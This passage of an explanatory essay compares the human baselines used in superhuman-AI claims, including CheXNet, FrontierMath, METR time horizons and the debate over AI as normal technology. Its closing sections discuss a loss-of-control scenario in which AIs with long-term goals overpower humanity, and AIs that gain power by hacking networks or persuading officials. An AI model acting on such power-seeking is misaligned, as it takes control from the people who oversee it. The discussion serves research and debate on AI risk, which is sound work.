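# Choosing the human baseline for superhuman AI: individuals, experts, or teams equipped with AI

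## What a claim of superhuman performance compares

Researchers call an AI system superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do. Chess is the standard example, since no human player can now beat the best engines. Outside a few games, the claim is harder to interpret because "people" can mean a schoolchild, an experienced specialist, the same specialist using an AI system, or a research institute. Each is a different baseline (the human performance the AI's is compared with), and one system can do far better than the schoolchild and much worse than the institute.

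The current dispute is mainly about two baselines. The unaided baseline is people working without AI, though they may have a calculator or a search engine. The equipped baseline is people, usually trained and in teams, using the AI tools and institutions available to them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, hold that equipped people are the right comparison. Their critics answer that a strong enough AI would outperform people however well equipped they were. Neither claim means much unless it specifies who competes with the AI and under what conditions.

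### The terms of a comparison

A claim that an AI is superhuman needs to specify which humans it is being compared with. About five years ago, OpenAI researchers trained a model on simple word problems and gave the same exam to a group of children between nine and twelve. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that the children scored 60% and the model 55%, and that the researchers were elated. The researchers had also written that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. The model was therefore 5 points behind the children who took the exam and 45 points behind what the researchers expected of a bright middle-school student.

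A complete claim of superhuman performance specifies which people the AI is compared with, how many of them there are, what tools they have, how much time and money each side may spend, how many attempts each side gets, what the task is, and how the answers are scored. Published claims often omit several of these details.

Even within one profession, whether a system counts as superhuman can depend on which members it is compared with. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) presented a neural network described as detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The paper compared the network with four Stanford radiologists, who had between 4 and 28 years of experience, on 420 images. It used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are positive) and recall (the share of positive images that are flagged). The network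 scored 0.435, and the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. The network therefore beat the radiologists' average and three of the four individually. It scored slightly below the fourth, with 95% intervals that overlap almost entirely (0.387 to 0.481 for the network, 0.390 to 0.492 for that radiologist).

That study also had no independent diagnosis to score against, so Rajpurkar and colleagues treated each reader's labels in turn as the truth for the others. The score therefore measures agreement with the other readers, and for every radiologist, those readers included the network. A radiologist who was right when the others were wrong lost points. None of the readers saw the patient's history or a side view, so the task was narrower than a radiologist's job.

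Access to tools can matter more than the number of people in a human baseline. The sceptical forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) includes a bet that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, would win a hundred games against all of humanity before humanity won one. The bet assumes that the humans get no computer help, but a footnote describes how they might get some anyway, by giving up ninety of the games to make AlphaZero, in effect, play against itself for 45 moves. An amateur relaying moves from a copy of AlphaZero would hold it about level, and so do better than eight billion people without an engine.

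AI systems have tools as well. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each system with its built-in tools, arguing that nobody deploys the bare model and that outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The paper concedes that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Its protocol gives the human sample the same instructions, response format and access to external tools as the AI. This is fair in principle, but "the same tools" is imprecise when the AI's tools are built in.

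Time and money get less attention than they should. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if the two fixes are identical. The time limit can also change whether the AI outperforms people, because its speed counts for a lot in a short contest, but people may catch up if they have weeks.

Researchers in natural language understanding (NLU) used to announce superhuman results on reading and inference tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the benchmarks behind those claims and found problems in the test data, the scoring methods and the way the benchmark makers had collected human answers, many of which favoured the systems. It concluded that the claims had no real support, but also that these flawed comparisons could not show that people were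 still better. Language models have improved enormously since 2023, so the paper's assessment of the systems is out of date, but its criticisms of the method still apply.

### From one adult to all of humanity

Sorted by how much stands behind the human side, the usual baselines run as follows.

1. A typical adult.
2. A typical expert, meaning somebody who has the relevant skill and uses it.
3. The best individual alive.
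4. A team of people.
5. A team with ordinary tools such as reference works, web search and a programming language.
6. A team with AI.
7. A whole institution, a research field, or humanity.

The order is only a rough ranking. A badly run team can do worse than its best member, and a research field can be anywhere from very weak to very strong depending on whether its members may use AI. The move from ordinary tools to AI also differs in kind from the other moves, because from there on the human score rises whenever the AI improves.

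The best individual is probably the hardest of these baselines to measure, although it looks like the clearest. The top score in a sample comes from one person, and recruiting another hundred people may raise it. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to reach the sample maximum, but choose the 99th percentile for their illustration of a very strong system because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that any practical sample will miss part of the human range.

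Interpreting a percentile requires knowing which population it refers to. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose such a sample has 1,000 members, of whom only five, all radiologists, can read a chest X-ray. A system at the 99th percentile for reading chest X-rays has outscored 990 people, but the ten it has not outscored may include all five radiologists. A system at the 99th percentile among radiologists would have outscored 99% of them.

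### The baselines in the main definitions

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The baseline is the best individual brain in each field. Bostrom considers organisations only as possible superintelligences, and excludes them because a company or the scientific community, though it can do things no individual can, is not an intellect and cannot hold a real-time conversation. The same paper mentions that producing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. An AI much smarter than the best of those engineers would meet the definition in that field, whether or not it could outperform all 400 working together.

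AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, uses a different standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) says high-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Unaided" means that the machines work without human help, but the definition doesn't limit what the workers may use. If they may use the same machines, the standard is very hard to meet, because a machine alone must do better than a worker using that machine. It is much easier to meet if they may not. The 2023 survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but some of the 1,714 respondents were probably forecasting different events.

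Google DeepMind's researchers have used several baselines. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by percentiles of skilled adults (AGI is artificial general intelligence). "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means outperforming 100% of humans. Only people who have the skill count, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those adults may use AI tools, and expect the answer to vary by task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative, because the realistic alternative to the car is a driver who has them.

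The newest and most demanding definition is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The system is compared with the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its strongest member or through a group of the ideal size, so beating a badly run team is not enough. Better technology makes people more capable, and in the limit humanity could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. The paper therefore fixes the comparison group as tens of thousands of coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. The AI should also be about ten times faster.

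The human baseline is therefore an entire research field that has to work without modern AI, which counts here as unaided despite its size. Genewein and colleagues also consider an equipped alternative, under which a system counts as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They set it aside partly because the bar could be much higher if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI, and partly because their label for it, "human obsolescence", suggests that people would no longer matter, even though somebody would still have to want the outputs.

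*Definitions and their baselines*

| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | Tools and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, Bostrom | The best human brain in practically every field | None stated |
| High-level machine intelligence, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Human workers at every task | Machines work unaided and must be cheaper; workers' tools not stated |
| Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues | The 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or all humans | Left open, AI tools included |
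| Artificial superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Ten years, technology of 2010 |

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", a baseline close to the bottom of the range. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind co-wrote the percentile scale, the protocol with the representative sample and the ten-year definition. Presumably they see no contradiction, since the three serve different purposes, but a reader who sees "human-level" or "superhuman" in a headline cannot tell which of the three is meant.

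### The FrontierMath competition

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics problems. They range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that Fields Medal winners find challenging. In 2025 Epoch organised a competition at MIT to get a human score to compare with the AI scores.

About forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject experts, took part in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use laptops, search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. In the terms of the list above, this is a team with ordinary tools. The winners got $1,000. Epoch chose seven general problems and sixteen advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, partly to suit the participants. The teams competed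 against o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that was then among the strongest on the benchmark and had one attempt at each problem.

The model solved 5 of the 23 problems (22%). The average team solved about 4.4 (19%), and team scores ranged from 13% to 26%. So the model beat the average team by less than one problem and scored below the best team. The eight teams' combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was about 35%, and those problems include all 5 that the model solved.

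Epoch thought the average understated human performance and the pooled score overstated it. No team had experts in all four advanced fields, which lowered the average, while pooling gave the humans about eight attempts to the model's one. A fair figure for the competition was probably between 20% and 30%.

That is still a figure for 23 unrepresentative problems. FrontierMath sorts its problems into three tiers of difficulty, and the competition leaned heavily towards the hardest: 70% of its problems came from Tier 3, against 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch therefore recomputed the scores with the benchmark's own proportions,

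$$\text{adjusted score} = 0.2\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2 + 0.4\,s_3,$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the shares of the competition problems solved in each tier. The average team rises to about 30% and the pooled teams to about 52%. These numbers are the source of Epoch's headline estimate that the human baseline on FrontierMath lies between 30% and 50%.

Epoch then gave a good reason to distrust them. The same formula gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, but the model had scored 19% when Epoch tested it directly on the full benchmark. Since the formula nearly doubled the only score that can be checked, it isn't a safe guide to the human scores, which can't be. Epoch suspected that the competition's easier problems were easier than usual for their tiers. The small number of these problems makes this worse. The percentages imply only four in Tier 1 and three in Tier 2, and those seven carry 60% of the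 weight. Solving one more or one fewer Tier 2 problem changes the model's adjusted score, or the pooled human score, by 13 points. If the formula inflated the human scores by the same factor as the model's, which is a natural guess, the human range would be more like 15% to 27%, with the model in between, roughly where the raw scores had put it.

The model also had an advantage in time. It spent 5 to 20 minutes on a problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite one. Epoch thought that people would have improved substantially with more hours.

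Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on a harder fourth tier in Epoch's tests in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Even the most generous reading of the MIT results, 52%, is far below both scores. Frontier models are now superhuman on FrontierMath relative to small teams who have an afternoon, a search engine and no AI. The competition did not measure how the same teams would do with a year, or with Claude.

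Epoch has since moved to problems that no human has solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a test of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. Mint reported in October that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, among the most famous in mathematics, and then several hundred other open problems. If the proofs hold up, the model has solved problems that the whole mathematics profession had not.

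That is an odd baseline, though, because an open problem is one that mathematicians have failed to solve with the effort they happen to have put in, which may be decades for one question and a few afternoons for another. By August 2026 they were also no longer working unaided, since AI systems had already settled some of Erdős's questions. The 68 problems remained open in a field that had AI, so the human side of the comparison has moved from the fifth line of the list to the seventh, and now includes the sixth as well.

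## The case for measuring against people without AI

Now that mathematicians work with AI, their results no longer show what people can do without it. There are still good reasons to measure that, even though hiring people and timing them without AI is slow, expensive and a little artificial.

One reason to measure against people without AI is that the comparison bears directly on whether a machine can replace a worker. Suppose a firm's clients have been happy for decades with accounts that people prepared on spreadsheets. If a machine working alone can prepare accounts as good as those, the firm can do without accountants. An accountant with AI may prepare better ones, but then the firm has to ask whether clients would pay for the improvement. Similar reasoning applies to dangerous work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a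 measure of AI ability partly because a capable enough system might develop weapons by itself. If developing a weapon used to require months of work by a skilled specialist and no longer does, the danger has grown, regardless of what a specialist with AI could now do.

An unaided baseline also stays the same as AI improves, so it can be used to track progress. Suppose the best model can complete programming tasks that take people up to four hours. A year later, a better model can complete eight-hour tasks, but programmers who use it now work twice as fast and finish those tasks in four hours. Measured by the time equipped programmers need, both models score four hours, and the improvement is missed.

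The third reason is that a human score should measure human skill. If people with AI do as well as the AI, they may be very skilled or may be copying its answers, like the amateur who relays AlphaZero's moves. Even someone who prefers Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison needs the unaided score, because measuring how much AI adds to a team requires knowing how the same people do without AI.

### How METR timed its baseliners

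METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has probably built the most influential unaided baseline. Its "time horizon" measures an AI's ability by how long people need to do the tasks it can do. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours.

To get the human times, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years of relevant experience on average. These "baseliners" worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents for up to eight hours a task, and a program scored the results. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. It recorded their screens and voices to catch cheating, and threw out attempts that used a forbidden AI tool.

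That describes HCAST, the largest of the three sets of tasks. METR handled the other two differently.

*The original METR task suite*

| Task set | Tasks | Human time per task | Who did them | AI allowed for people? | How METR set the task's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps in software work) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | Not stated | Typical time of successful attempts |
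| HCAST (varied software tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals | No | Typical time of successful attempts, or an estimate where METR had none |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering) | 7 | 8 hours | Outside professionals | Yes | Fixed at 8 hours |

The standard example of an unaided baseline therefore includes some people who could use AI. On RE-Bench, the baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an AI passes if it reaches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. Because these people could use AI tools, Kwa and colleagues warn that the pass mark may be too high. RE-Bench accounts for only seven of the suite's 170 tasks, but all seven are among the longest, and the suite has few others of that length.

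The typical time is a geometric mean. If two people succeed, one in an hour and one in four, the task's length is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because human times are spread roughly evenly around their middle on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicts the models' results better.

METR then runs each AI agent several times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

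$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when $t = h$. If $\beta$ is 1, it rises to 80% on tasks a quarter as long. The measured 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so a system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a working day would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of an hour or two.

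### How much depends on the people

METR counts an AI's failures but excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Some people failed because they lacked the expertise or got bored, and METR didn't want to treat those failures as information about the task. But on many of the longest tasks, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. If the estimate includes only people who found a task manageable, the task looks shorter than it is, and an AI that solves it gets too little credit.

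*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to see how much this matters. Counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time (how long the best horizon takes to double) changes by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more robust than any single horizon. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the trend too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

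How baseliners are paid also affects their results. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their own baseliners, using the same method as for the models. The baseliners had up to eight hours for each task, so their horizon should have been about eight hours, but it was only about 1.5. METR thinks this was largely due to its payment scheme, because a baseliner who was likely to fail could earn more by guessing or by giving up and moving on to another task.

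This is a serious problem for anybody using the data to say when AI overtakes people. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the point where an AI's success curve crosses the human one. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's baseliners at every task length, which is why its horizon came out at more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, that horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. We can learn little about the AI from a number that depends so heavily on the human baseline. METR's own definition is far less sensitive because it uses only how long tasks take people, not how often they fail.

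### The latest readings

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The best model in that release, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729). The horizon's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR has since corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so these values are not final.

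By May the suite was too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new suite on 20 November. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is a fair description of the situation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is second-hand and round, but it is the latest.

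The update also has tasks that call for judgment, on which the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results did not surprise him.

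METR cautions that a one-week horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for a week, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever a person does in a week. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within these tasks, the 50% success rate is an average over very different results. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 (whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes) always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

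Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated the relationship from the data instead of assuming, as METR did, that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord likes human time as a common measure for very different tasks, but points out that some simple spatial problems are quick for people and hard for AIs, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and an AI almost none.

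### Most human baselines are worse

METR's baseline has many faults, but METR reported most of them itself, which is unusual. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), from the machine learning conference ICML, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models and concluded that most of the comparisons are not very trustworthy. Many studies had too few people. In others, the people and the AI did different tasks under the same name. Studies often documented too little for readers to judge whether the comparison was fair.

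The position paper draws on psychology, economics and political science, fields with long experience of measuring differences between groups of people. Its checklist covers how researchers design, carry out and report a baseline. The paper uses the same checklist to review the 115 studies.

A separate standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), shows what such requirements look like in practice. A developer that reports a human baseline should state:

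- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the developer recruited them;
- how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- the conditions of the test, including what resources they could use.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment or earlier models' scores. These requirements are not demanding by the standards of a psychology journal.

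### Finding people who don't use AI

A more careful study still needs skilled people who work without AI, and they are becoming rare. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four AI agents at once. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. OpenAI is a very atypical employer, but other software firms are presumably moving the same way.

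People who would give up that much are unlikely to volunteer for a week of work without AI. Those who do volunteer may be the ones who get little out of AI, or who never learned to use it, and neither group represents the profession. Regular users may also be out of practice at working without it. If programmers get slower at working alone, the same task takes longer in human time, and an AI that can do it gets a longer time horizon without having improved. The baseline would then change over time, and its stability was one of the main reasons for using it.

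Researchers can respond by keeping the old measurements. If a task took skilled people three hours in 2024, that remains true however people work later, and researchers can give the same task to every new model. Genewein and colleagues do something similar when they limit their hypothetical experts to technology available in 2010.

This seems a good reply for old tasks, but it does little for new ones. Most of the tasks with measured human times are now too easy for frontier models, and METR mostly relied on estimates for the harder ones. Collecting new times quickly gets expensive. The human attempts behind METR's 2025 paper total 2,529 hours, which is enough for about 63 attempts at a 40-hour task, and many of those would fail.

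### Individuals and organisations

Outperforming an individual is also weak evidence that an AI would outperform an organisation. No task in METR's original suite involves working with or against anyone else. Few of the tasks heavily penalise a single mistake, and the environment generally doesn't change unless the agent changes it. The FrontierMath competition did use teams, but only for an afternoon.

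METR's individuals also lacked an employee's familiarity with the project. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises reading a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need, since neither knows the project.

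That may explain part of the discrepancy between METR's time horizons and OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. So the 50% horizon inside OpenAI seems to be a few hours at most, while METR's latest is about a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

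But the two figures may refer to different people. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code and METR's week assumes a newcomer, then dividing 40 hours by 5 to 18 gives roughly two to eight hours, close to OpenAI's figures. This conversion is rough, because the ratio comes from a handful of small problems in one repository and a newcomer's disadvantage probably shrinks over a week. Naam is also right that real work is messier than a benchmark, and OpenAI's own success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, a difference in baselines could explain some of what looks like a failure of the AI.

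A defender of the unaided baseline can accept all this. Firms mostly hire and dismiss people one at a time, so the individual is the right comparison for that decision. The newcomer's disadvantage should also matter less as AI becomes able to handle longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that can handle a month-long task might be able to learn about a project as they do.

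An individual baseline can't establish that an organisation could run without people. Most of the OpenAI specialists whom iXBT cites still credit people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One of them thought he was better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, but he was not at all sure that this would last.

### When people can't judge the answer

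Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that testing whether an AI is better than the best people requires someone who can recognise the better answer, and in many fields the only available judges are those same people. Better recruitment would not solve this problem.

His main example is chess. In 1970, grandmasters could have tested a chess program by grading its moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have stopped being reliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Ten years later the grades would have been worthless. Nobody noticed a problem, because programs can play each other and the results show which is stronger.

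Medicine has no such contest. Suppose an AI finds a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see one. If the radiologists' reading is the answer key, the AI's correct finding counts as a mistake, and a better system gets a lower score. CheXNet's test, which scored each reader by agreement with the others, had the same weakness. Somebody could check a year later whether the patient developed a cancer that doctors can see, though Manheim doubts that anyone would. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors will not prescribe a drug they consider a mistake, so nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

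Manheim allows exceptions where competition reveals the stronger side, where mathematicians can check a proof they could not have found, and where accident counts show whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Code can also be run and scientific predictions tested, so his problem mainly affects work where results arrive late or never, or where people refuse to try the AI's suggestion. Even measurable outcomes can fail to show how large a lead is. Self-driving cars have to obey the speed limit, so their accident record doesn't show whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

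METR scores its original suite automatically, without a human judge, but the suite can't measure performance beyond what people have already achieved. METR confirmed that every task was possible by having a person complete it at least once, so an AI can get a perfect score by doing everything that some person has done. The newer judgment tasks do rely on human judges, so METR's staff could in principle reject a good AI-designed evaluation because it was too clever for them to understand. They probably rejected all the evaluations this time because of ordinary design flaws, but the same score would be harder to interpret if it came from a much stronger model.

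## The case for measuring against people equipped with AI

Doctors who check an AI's diagnosis, or engineers who defend a network against an AI attacker, will increasingly have AI systems of their own. A test of what they can do without AI would underestimate them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, builds a general argument on this idea. Five months later they restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). The argument has three premises:

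1. AI's effect on the world depends on power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence.
2. People get their power from tools and institutions, not from their biology.
3. AI is one of those tools.

They conclude that the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI, and that progress in AI can improve both.

### Capability and power

A familiar argument for superintelligence is that species can be ranked by intelligence and the ranking need not stop at humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence has no clear definition across species and can't be measured on a single scale. More importantly, they think we should compare power instead. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes this passage and says it obscures more than it clarifies. But even people who worry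 about powerful AI see a problem with the ranking. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

Capability is what a system can do on a task under given conditions, and a very capable system can still have little power. Narayanan and Kapoor use air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, as an example of how slowly institutions change. Even if an AI designed an excellent replacement tomorrow, flights wouldn't change until regulators, airlines and controllers adopted it. They also argue that an AI can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside it. For example, a better model would still need permission to run a drug trial and would have to wait for the results.

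The distinction is sound, but capability is also a way of getting power. An AI that can break into a network doesn't need the owner's permission, and an AI that can persuade an official may get permission it would otherwise lack. So even if we care only about power, we still have to compare capabilities, though hacking and persuasion matter much more than skills like chess.

### Tools rather than biology

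One section of the essay is titled "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) had already given numbers to support this claim in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They credit the scientific revolution with a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, to the extent that such comparisons mean anything, and a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure. Yet human brains are the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, or maybe a little smaller. On this account, Newton got further than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on.

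Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, objected to this premise, arguing that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they did not expect a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections. The brain's limits don't set a fixed limit on forecasting, because people today forecast elections better than their ancestors could by using polls, data and training, and some future training may come from research done with AI.

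This argument seems right, but the title overstates it. A chimpanzee couldn't learn from a library, because using one takes a certain kind of brain. Barak and Edelman think people's advantage over chimpanzees lies mainly in passing on knowledge, but that ability presumably has a biological basis too. The historical record shows that people can achieve more than their unaided scores suggest, but not that they can do so without limit. A person can read only so many pages a day, which starts to matter when the tool writes more than its user can check.

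Carlsmith points out that AI agents can also form groups and make and use technology, perhaps better than people do. If tools and organisation explain human power, an AI could become powerful in the same way.

The philosophy paper *Extended Intelligence* (2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. It argues that intelligence belongs to agents in contexts, because part of what explains the disposition lies outside the agent. A programmer who works without AI, for example, still has a keyboard, a compiler and fifty years of other people's code. On this view, her score without AI measures her ability in that context, not a "real" ability independent of her tools, and the AI's score depends on its context too. That makes the equipped baseline as legitimate as the unaided one, though it doesn't determine which to use.

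### How much AI the human side gets

Even if we accept all three premises, we still need to know which AI the people have. If they can use the system they are competing with, they can copy its answers, and no AI could count as superhuman. If they have only weak tools, they may fall behind quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use two human baselines. When they explain what makes people powerful, they include AI among the tools. But when they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, they ask only that the trained people have "simple automated tools" and preferably work in teams. Using this weaker baseline makes the prediction bolder, because AI could outperform people with simple tools even if it never outperformed people equipped with the best AI.

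People won't necessarily keep up just because AI helps both sides. Suppose an AI scores 60 on a test and a team using it scores 70. A year later, the AI scores 90 and the team 92. Both have improved, but the team's lead has fallen from 10 points to 2. The argument is a good reason to put people equipped with AI on the human side of the comparison, but how well they do is an empirical question.

### The AI CEO and the AI adviser

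Barak and Edelman were clearer about the kind of AI available to people. They wanted to assess the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems with their own goals overpower humanity. They pointed out that such an AI would have to be more powerful than future humanity, which will also have AI. So the relevant contest is between people aided by short-term AI and a long-term AI, which may also have short-term AI to help it.

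"Short-term" here refers to goals. A short-term AI produces something that others can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a program or a stock portfolio for next week. It may also act in the world, for example by driving a car. A long-term AI pursues goals like maximising a company's value over the next decade, and nobody can assess its strategy with confidence until the results are known.

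The loss-of-control scenario then depends on two hypotheses. The first is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, and the second is that in several key domains *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. Barak and Edelman doubt the second much more. If it is false, people can get most of the benefit of AI from systems with short-term goals and use those systems to defend themselves.

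They imagine two firms with AI engineers, one led by a human chief executive and the other staffed entirely by AI. In the human-led firm, an AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision, recommend one, and explain how it would improve something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human decides and later checks whether market share went up.

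The AI CEO instead follows a strategy that has no short explanation. Its individual steps may not improve any measurable goal, and the firm benefits only if it sticks with the whole plan. The strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that is correct because of an enormous tree of possible replies. The board would have to follow the AI blindly, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so.

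The disagreement is about whether the real world contains many strategies that are much better than the alternatives but impossible to explain. If a good strategy usually comes with an explanation that people can check, the adviser gives the human firm nearly everything the AI CEO could. Barak and Edelman think this is likely, partly because checking a solution is generally easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took people thousands of years to discover.

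### How far ahead it pays to think

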